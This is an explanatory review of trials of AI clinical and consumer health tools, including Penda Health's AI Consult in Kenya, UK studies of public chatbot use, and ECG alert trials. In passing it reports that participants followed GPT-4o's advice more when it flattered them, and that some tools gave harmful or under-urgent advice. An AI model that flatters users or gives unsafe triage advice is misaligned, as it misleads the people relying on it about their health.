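In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until the AI tool's yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says about half of the tool's recommendations are helpful and the others are seldom wrong.

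### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of the two studies. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI; the other was at Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

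A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results for the main study period, which began on March 1. The error rates are worked out from the relative and absolute reductions in the paper.

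| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The improvement depended on getting clinicians to use the advice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Colleagues and managers at Penda then coached the clinicians, and Penda told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed near 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran in the background without showing them its alerts.

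OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) presented the result as errors that the tool had prevented, and estimated that it would avert treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. But physicians identified these errors by reading visit records, and they often disagreed. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only a little better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Because the raters were blinded, random disagreement can't explain why one group did better, but it does make the estimate of 29,000 visits less definite than it sounds.

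Fuller notes could explain some of the difference. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where raters reading a note can't distinguish a clinician who never asked a question from one who asked but didn't write down the answer. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the records, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did (19% and 22%, against 13%). The researchers acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had checked the notes as clinicians wrote them, so the notes may have come to suit LLM graders.

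Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to detect one of this size.

The physicians judged that more than half of the visits without AI contained a treatment error, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days. Most of the errors therefore can't have prevented a quick recovery, though some may have done harm that took longer to appear, such as antibiotic resistance.

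Counting visits to other clinics as a sign of bad care could also mislead researchers. Patients who received medication that the physicians considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterward (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the drugs they think they need.

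### The randomized trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended, and covered all 16 of Penda's clinics. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it.

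Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. A patient counted as a treatment failure if they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem. Safety problems ranged from an inappropriate prescription or a missed diagnosis to death.

The same six Kenyan family physicians rated the records and decided which patients were treatment failures. Two of them separately reviewed each reported event, without knowing whether the clinician had AI, and a third decided if they couldn't agree. So the gap between the ratings and the outcome didn't come from using different experts with different standards. But the outcome also involved expert opinion, since calling a prescription inappropriate is a judgment about the care as well as about what happened to the patient.

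The table compares the panel's ratings of 2,000 records with the trial's other measurements. An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI.

| Measure | Type | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis | Expert rating | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan | Expert rating | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Comprehensive notes | Expert rating | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
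| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | Process | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | Process | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| High patient satisfaction | Patient's opinion | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Outcome | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | Outcome | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The ratings used a five-point scale, so 1.71 is the ratio of the odds of getting a higher rating. Clinicians with AI did clearly better on all three ratings, and neither group did clearly better on any other measure in the table.

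The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these responses were unjustified. Only 232 responses ignored the advice completely, so most of the 716 that the panel considered unjustified must have followed it at least in part.

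### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The AI group did slightly worse on these raw figures, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors it. Both results can be right because the proportion of patients in each group varied widely between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware.

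This can reverse a comparison. In an invented example with two clinics, clinic A's patients are sicker, and most of the patients without AI attend clinic B.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 failures in 2,000 patients (3.0%) | 32 in 800 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 15 in 2,000 (0.75%) | 32 in 3,200 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 75 in 4,000 (1.9%) | 64 in 4,000 (1.6%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI in each clinic. It is higher with AI overall because half of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients, compared with a fifth of the other group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem, and the trial's adjustment for clinic and clinician did something similar.

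The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, and it was part of the trial's main analysis. Also adjusting for patients' age, diagnosis and other characteristics moved it slightly further in the AI's favor, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). But the estimate is based on only 196 failures across 16 clinics, or about 12 per clinic. Estimates for 14 of the clinics favored the AI, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model used for them pulls each clinic's result toward the average.

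The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, which adds some uncertainty. These 90 patients are only about 1% of the total, but that is a lot of missing outcomes compared with the 196 failures.

### Why better ratings did not bring clearly better results

The simplest explanation is that the trial had too few treatment failures to detect a realistic benefit. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to a lower event rate than they expected, but the failure rate without AI was 2%, as they had planned for. The bigger problem was that they designed the trial to detect a drop from 2% to 1%, and few kinds of advice could halve a failure rate that is already so low.

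If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, the 13% reduction in errors that raters found in the earlier study would reduce failures by about 13%, from 2.0% to roughly 1.75%, unless the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors. Using this trial's allowance for clustering, researchers would need about 138,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, gave NPR a similar figure of about 139,000 for detecting a meaningful difference. So even if the raters were right about every error, this trial would probably have ended without a significant result.

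Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is reasonable in absolute terms, since their interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But the relative effect could still be large, because the lower end of the interval for the odds ratio, 0.55, would mean about 45% fewer failures.

Another reason to expect a small effect is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and a viral cold goes away whether or not the treatment plan is good.

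#### Was two weeks too short?

Some benefits of good care take longer than 14 days to show. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. The baby with the heart defect might well have counted as a success if Njeri had sent him home, because his cold would have cleared up.

If the tool were producing benefits of this kind, however, it should already have changed how clinicians handled such conditions, and the trial found no sign of this. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed, compared with 5.5% for the others, and started treatment in 17% of the newly diagnosed patients, compared with 24%. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests a hidden long-term gain. Clinicians with AI also classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the LLM may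 have identified some patients as already having diabetes rather than being at risk. That would be an improvement, but it is only a possible explanation.

#### Did clinicians ignore good advice?

Advice can't help patients if clinicians don't act on it, and the panel thought clinicians often responded badly to red alerts. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians intensively in the earlier study. This probably weakened any effect on patients, but it can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians followed the advice enough to get clearly better ratings.

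The panel may also have been wrong about the alerts, since its members had only the record, while the clinician had met the patient. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), an earlier review of Penda's first LLM tool, gives another reason not to assume that more compliance would be better. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the tool's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the final record, even though clinicians changed their notes in only 38% of all visits. The tool fully removed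 a risk in the clinician's first notes in 118 visits, about the same number as received harmful advice.

#### Was the comparison group already too good?

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI might help more in clinics with lower standards than Penda, which audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. Penda's low failure rate is consistent with this. But the physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, so by their standards there was plenty of room to improve.

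The comparison group may also have learned from the AI. Korom and colleagues found that as clinicians used AI Consult over several weeks, the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial randomized clinicians without regard to their previous group, about half of its comparison group had been using the tool until days before the trial. Clinicians in the comparison group also worked alongside colleagues who still had it. Any such learning would make the AI's effect look smaller, but it should have narrowed the gap in ratings as well as the gap in outcomes.

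#### Did the AI mainly improve the notes?

The AI influenced the record most directly, and the raters saw only the record. In the trial, clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes. A written plan that includes advice to drink fluids and return if the fever persists will get a better rating than one that doesn't, even if both clinicians told the patient the same thing. Peabody and colleagues had already found that records leave out much of what physicians do.

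The process measures support this explanation, because they depend less on how well a clinician writes. Patients with a fever received antibiotics about as often with AI (76%) as without it (79%). The panel judged the antibiotic treatment, including decisions to withhold drugs, to be correct for 42% of these patients with AI and 46% without it. With only 315 such patients, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, but the rate of correct treatment was slightly lower with AI.

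One result suggests that the AI changed treatment as well as notes. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group (interval 4 to 25 cents), a difference that can't come from better writing. The saving was more than the four cents that the LLM cost. Agweyu and colleagues think the clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. However, they hadn't planned this analysis, and cheaper drugs don't necessarily make patients healthier.

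A mixture of these explanations fits the evidence best. AI Consult improved the records and probably some decisions, but few of those decisions affected whether a patient recovered within two weeks, and the trial was too small to measure the effect of those that did. It's also possible that the tool has almost no effect on health.

The researchers are more hopeful, arguing that gradual improvements in process "may ultimately translate into meaningful gains for patient outcomes" if earlier theories of how care works are right. They cite Donabedian's 1966 paper, but Donabedian himself treated outcomes as the final test. The trial shows that experts approve of the process. It is still an assumption that this process leads to better health at Penda. Mateen called the results "reassuring but also sobering" in the statement from the University of Birmingham.

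### What other LLM trials measured

Two large Chinese trials from January 2026 had positive results, but neither measured patients' health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. Patients spent about three and a half minutes telling PreA their symptoms before they saw a specialist, who received a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

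Consultations took 3.1 minutes on average when patients had used PreA by themselves and 4.4 minutes when they hadn't. Shorter consultations are a benefit in a crowded hospital. The specialists also rated PreA's reports more highly for coordinating care (3.7 out of 5, against 1.7). But the reports in the comparison group contained only the patient's age and sex, so the difference mostly shows that specialists prefer some information to almost none.

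Tao and colleagues also checked whether PreA changed what the specialists decided. Blinded experts had rated its reports well above the specialists' own notes (4.5 versus 2.5 for diagnosis). But the researchers detected no difference between the groups in the diagnoses, tests or treatments the specialists recorded. They take this as reassurance that the specialists weren't simply copying the AI. The result also means that any benefit to patients' health would have to come from something other than the recorded decisions, such as a better conversation.

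*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which all 2,113 participants, from 11 provinces, used the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive short video lessons beforehand on how to use it. Raters then scored each participant's awareness of their own health needs from the text of the chat. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without them, though the participants' ratings of their own awareness hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72).

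Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial tested the lessons, not the advice. Li and colleagues had wanted a group that received ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and those available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded. They instead compared the chats with 110 recorded consultations from clinics. The chatbot scored higher for diagnosis (4.1 against 2.9), but these scores were also ratings, and the participants in that comparison were not randomly assigned. The researchers leave measuring long-term health to later studies.

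Researchers could more easily measure survival in sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because it kills many more patients than the illnesses seen in a primary care clinic. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial that randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego either to work as usual or to receive feedback from an LLM on whether they had followed the official rules for treating sepsis. The primary outcome was how often physicians followed the rules, and deaths within 30 days were a secondary outcome.

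### An alert that reduced deaths

In 2024, Lin and colleagues published a trial in which an older kind of AI passed a harder test. The system reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and predicts which hospital patients are likely to die. It sends the doctor a report and a warning if the patient's risk is high. It is not an LLM and doesn't write advice.

One trial in the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians to two groups. In one group, doctors received AI warnings based on patients' ECGs. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other. Almost all of the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the system had classified as high risk. Their death rate was 31% lower with the warnings (hazard ratio 0.69, interval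 0.53 to 0.90). This was the only randomized trial in the review to report a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. The review's only trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid scored doctors on written cases rather than on patient outcomes.

The ECG trial had two advantages over the one in Kenya. It took place in hospitals, where death was common enough to study. Roughly 630 patients died, compared with six in Kenya. Its warnings also flagged the patients who had the most to gain from quick action, while AI Consult commented on every visit, including those of patients who would have recovered anyway.

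The warnings also seem to have changed what doctors did. Topol writes that they typically led to a transfer to intensive care and made doctors more aware of the risk. He says nobody could determine exactly how the warnings saved lives, because patients in the high-risk group died of many different causes. An expert would have had little to rate in one of these warnings, because it contained a prediction but no treatment plan.

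In a related trial, the technology didn't produce such a result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a system that checks ECGs for signs that the heart pumps too little blood with each beat. Deaths were about equally common with the system (4.3%) and without it (4.5%). Doctors who had the system were also no more likely to order an ultrasound scan of the heart, the usual way to confirm the problem (17.1% against 17.3%).

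## What happens when the public uses the advice and follows it?

In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians decided what to do with the LLM's advice before it reached the patient. People who ask a chatbot at home have to describe the problem and judge the answer themselves. Two British randomized studies tested how well this works. In one, people using chatbots often missed the right answer even though the models could produce it. In the other, most people reported following the advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about a hobby.

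### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK residents to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. They chose from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists.

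The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. For most of the control group, that was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. The control group's figures in the table come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

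| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | About 43% |

People without a chatbot (the control group) had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group on the course of action. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

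In Bean and colleagues' study, chatbot users were worse than other participants at naming conditions, but they chose the right course of action about as often. Whether a sick person goes to the hospital probably matters more than whether they can name the disease, so the conclusion on the study's project page, that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment, is too strong.

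The weaknesses also differed between the two questions. When given the full scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition, so most of the failures on that question arose in the conversation or afterward. But the models alone chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average. Even if every participant had described the scenario fully and followed the model's recommendation, they would have improved on the control group by only about 13 percentage points.

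### Where the right answers got lost

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. Only about 34% of participants then named one in their final answer. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points during the conversation, and by another 35 between the model's mention of a relevant condition and the participant's final answer.

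The loss during the conversation came partly from information people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, and The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the model suggested indigestion.

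Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants given the brain hemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o told one of them that it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room. The other had added that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. Sudden onset is an important clue, so the advice reasonably depended on it, but a doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

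The models made some of the errors themselves. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a model advised a participant in the British study to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The later loss is harder to explain by missing information, because the right answer was already on the screen, though usually next to wrong ones. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants named 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A panel that marks an answer as good because it includes the right diagnosis would miss this problem.

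The gap between the models alone and the people using them may look larger than it should. Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the comparison was somewhat misleading because people with expertise had probably written the queries for the models. The scoring may also have favored the models, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. A model that listed many conditions therefore had more chances than a participant who named one or two. Neither point affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, which shows whether using a chatbot helped.

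Participants' opinions of the chatbots were also a poor guide to whether the chatbots had helped them. Bean and colleagues report that people who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for testing with people. One was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They took the 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models' scores and their users' results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

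The other substitute was a simulated patient. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a person with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right course of action 57% of the time, well above the rates for human participants. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

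More importantly, the simulations didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated scores had no relationship with the human ones for naming conditions, and a weak one for the course of action. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected for some models. Even so, a developer who relied on either substitute would have badly overestimated how well people would do.

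### Decisions by people who weren't ill

The participants earned £2.25 for responding online to written cases about conditions they didn't have, so the study measured their decisions and not their health. As in other tests of this kind, the right answers were the ones the doctors had agreed on. Someone with real chest pain might try harder, ask more questions or go to the hospital regardless of what the chatbot recommends. Ethan Goh, who led the GPT-4 trial with physicians, told The New York Times in the article republished by The Star that people may use chatbots differently when they ask about their own health.

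Real illness could also make the task harder. Participants had a doctor's description of the symptoms and could have copied all of it. A sick person has to notice the symptoms and find words for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical chatbots begin after someone has already done this work. To show how much doctors learn by taking a history, the paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one.

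### Advice on people's own problems

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied what happens when people ask an AI about real problems and then decide whether to follow its advice. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about their situation and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

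The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen problem. These groups differed in whether GPT-4o's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific steps, and whether GPT-4o could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. People in the ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report their well-being and whether they had followed any advice.

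#### How the researchers screened for harmful advice

Because people would be discussing real problems, the researchers built an automatic check for harmful messages based on expert ratings. Licensed clinicians, career coaches and family or relationship counselors wrote rubrics and graded about 6,700 sample answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each answer, and a third stepped in if their grades differed by more than one point.

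The experts often disagreed, with kappa ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 across fields. The researchers excluded graders with a kappa below 0.21 and removed answers on which the grades still varied too much, which left 6,274 answers. They then trained a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the grades.

On answers it hadn't seen before, one version of this checker matched the experts' exact grade 70% of the time. The version used in the trial only had to separate safe answers from harmful ones, and it agreed with the experts 96% of the time. That test was easier because it used fairly clear cases. It compared grades 0 and 1 with grades 3 and 4, leaving out the middle of the scale, and the researchers had already removed the most disputed answers.

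During the trial, the checker screened every message from GPT-4o, and the system replaced any flagged message before the participant saw it. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all GPT-4o messages to be potentially harmful. Without the checker, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one. Instructions that stressed safety made no detectable difference to this rate.

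These figures are reassuring about ordinary questions, but the review covered only flagged messages, so the count leaves out any harmful advice the checker missed. Advice can also be harmless without being useful. The professionals graded how far an answer departed from good practice, but nobody rated whether the trial's advice was likely to solve the person's problem.

#### Most people followed it

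At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about a hobby. Giving GPT-4o access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people in the most severe problem category, 62% reported following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear sign that people were more cautious when the advice had larger consequences or was harder to reverse.

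Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and the researchers acknowledge that people may misremember or give the answer they think the researchers want. "Following advice" could also mean anything from going for a walk to leaving a job. The true rate may therefore be lower, but it would have to be much lower before failure to act could explain the well-being results.

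#### They felt no better for it

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to where they started, than people who had discussed a hobby (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower on the same comparison, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Combined scores like this usually have a standard deviation of about 1. If this one does, the study rules out all but a very small average benefit over a chat about hobbies, so it is much more informative than a trial that was too small to detect one.

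At follow-up, people who reported following the advice had improved by 0.11 points more than people who didn't. In the hobby group, which served as the control, the difference was 0.17 points, so the 0.11-point difference doesn't show that the advice worked. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

Roughly 6% to 8% of participants in each group got worse by the study's clinical measures of depression or anxiety. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies as among those who had received advice. Without that control group, readers might also have wrongly blamed the chatbot for the worsening.

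#### What the hobby group can and can't show

The hobby chat was an active control, meaning the comparison group got something similar to the treatment instead of nothing. This separates the effect of advice on a problem from the effect of a pleasant conversation, which other studies have found can lift people's mood for a while. But because every participant talked to a chatbot, the study couldn't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

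The control group got advice too. GPT-4o offered about 0.4 suggestions per exchange in the hobby chats, and most people reported following them. If a new recipe or a better running route improves well-being as much as advice about a difficult boss, the two groups will look the same even though both kinds of advice work. Luettgau and colleagues found that well-being had returned roughly to its starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large shared benefit unlikely, though only a comparison with a group that had no chat could rule it out.

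Well-being may also be the wrong outcome to measure for some of the advice. A person who rewrites their résumé on GPT-4o's suggestion could feel no different after three weeks but get a better job after three months. The study measured how people felt, which is a lot to expect one 20-minute conversation to change, especially in a general sample where many people had fairly mild problems. It also can't show what happens to people in crisis or to those who consult a chatbot every day for months.

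### Would newer models do better?

Both studies used models released in 2024, which are now well behind the best ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company's current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, according to The Star. The increase in follow-up questions is probably more relevant. The older models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so greater medical knowledge could add little there. They had more room to improve at choosing the course of action.

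Newer products can still get that choice wrong. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases they wrote and varied in 16 ways each. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies overall it recommended less urgent care than doctors considered necessary. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the message mentioned, as real patients often do, that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were toward less urgent care.

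Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this test resembled an exam, because ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions. They gave five recent models 17 scenarios both in that format and as messages a patient might write, and the models did somewhat better with the messages. This is a fair criticism of the 52% figure, but neither study involved human users. Bean and colleagues had already found that a model's good answers don't guarantee that the person using it will decide well.

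A larger trial with people may help to settle this. Researchers in Wuhan randomly assigned Chinese adults, with a target of 6,360, to look up a written case with either the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine. Participants judged the diagnosis and urgency before and after using the tool, so the researchers can measure how much each tool changed their answers. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registry entry on Syfrah (2025) gives no results. The design could favor DeepSeek because the researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If hurried participants give worse answers, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group.

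### Better interviews

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot can ask for them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with people who had real symptoms. They used the Fitbit app to randomly assign 13,917 people to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version answered health questions and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions that doctors learn or with questions the model chose.

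The researchers compared the chatbot's suggestions with the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them. The four versions that interviewed users were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let users lead, and each was significantly better. The correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions 78% of the time when the chatbot asked the standard questions and 72% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that consumer chatbots miss useful information by letting the user lead, as they usually do.

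It is weaker evidence about results for patients. Only 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, reported a diagnosis, and people who see a clinician may differ from those who don't. The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what the user understood or did. It therefore left out the step where the larger of the two losses in the Oxford study occurred, between the chatbot mentioning a relevant condition and the participant naming one. If a better interview had raised the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition from 69% to the 95% that the models reached alone, but participants had still carried only about half of those mentions into their final answers, about 47% would have named a relevant condition. The control group achieved the same result without a chatbot. A good interview might also produce a shorter and more accurate list that is easier to use, but researchers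 would have to test that with users.

A later Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), also compares versions of a chatbot. People preparing for a doctor's appointment used one of three versions, which differed only in the instructions given to the chatbot. This design can show which instructions work best, but not whether preparing with any of the versions is better than preparing without a chatbot.

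### Practice and purpose-built products

People may also get better at using chatbots. Some participants in the Oxford study noticed a model's mistake and steered the conversation back to the right answer, so the skill doesn't require medical training. But Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, which doesn't show that they were better at telling good advice from bad. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice when GPT-4o flattered them more. Someone who recovers from a cold after following a chatbot's advice learns little about whether the advice was good, so practice alone may mostly increase trust.

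Chatbots designed as therapy could plausibly do more for mental health than one conversation with a general-purpose model. They can follow an established treatment over many sessions, and their users often have symptoms that leave more room for improvement. Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers have tested such products for depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but there is no consensus on how well they work in the long term. Their own null result isn't evidence against these products, because they tested neither a therapy program nor a clinical group. It does affect how to interpret a positive trial, because if the comparison group is on a waiting list, an improvement could come from the therapy or from having something friendly to talk to. A control group that chats about hobbies for the same number of sessions would help to separate the two.

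## Do research ideas that experts prefer turn out better?

A research idea is easier to test than most advice because one person can write it down, another can carry it out, and experts can judge it at both stages. Researchers at Stanford University did this with ideas from people and from an LLM. Experts scored the LLM's ideas higher as written proposals, but that lead disappeared after other researchers had carried out the ideas.

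### Scoring ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Forty-nine of them each had ten days to propose a new prompting method, a way of instructing an LLM so that it does a task better. To produce the AI's ideas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic and ranked them. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

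The researchers wanted reviewers to judge the ideas, not the writing. People and AI wrote proposals on the same seven topics using the same template, and an LLM rewrote every proposal in a single style. In a small test, experts could then tell the AI's proposals from people's only half the time, no better than guessing.

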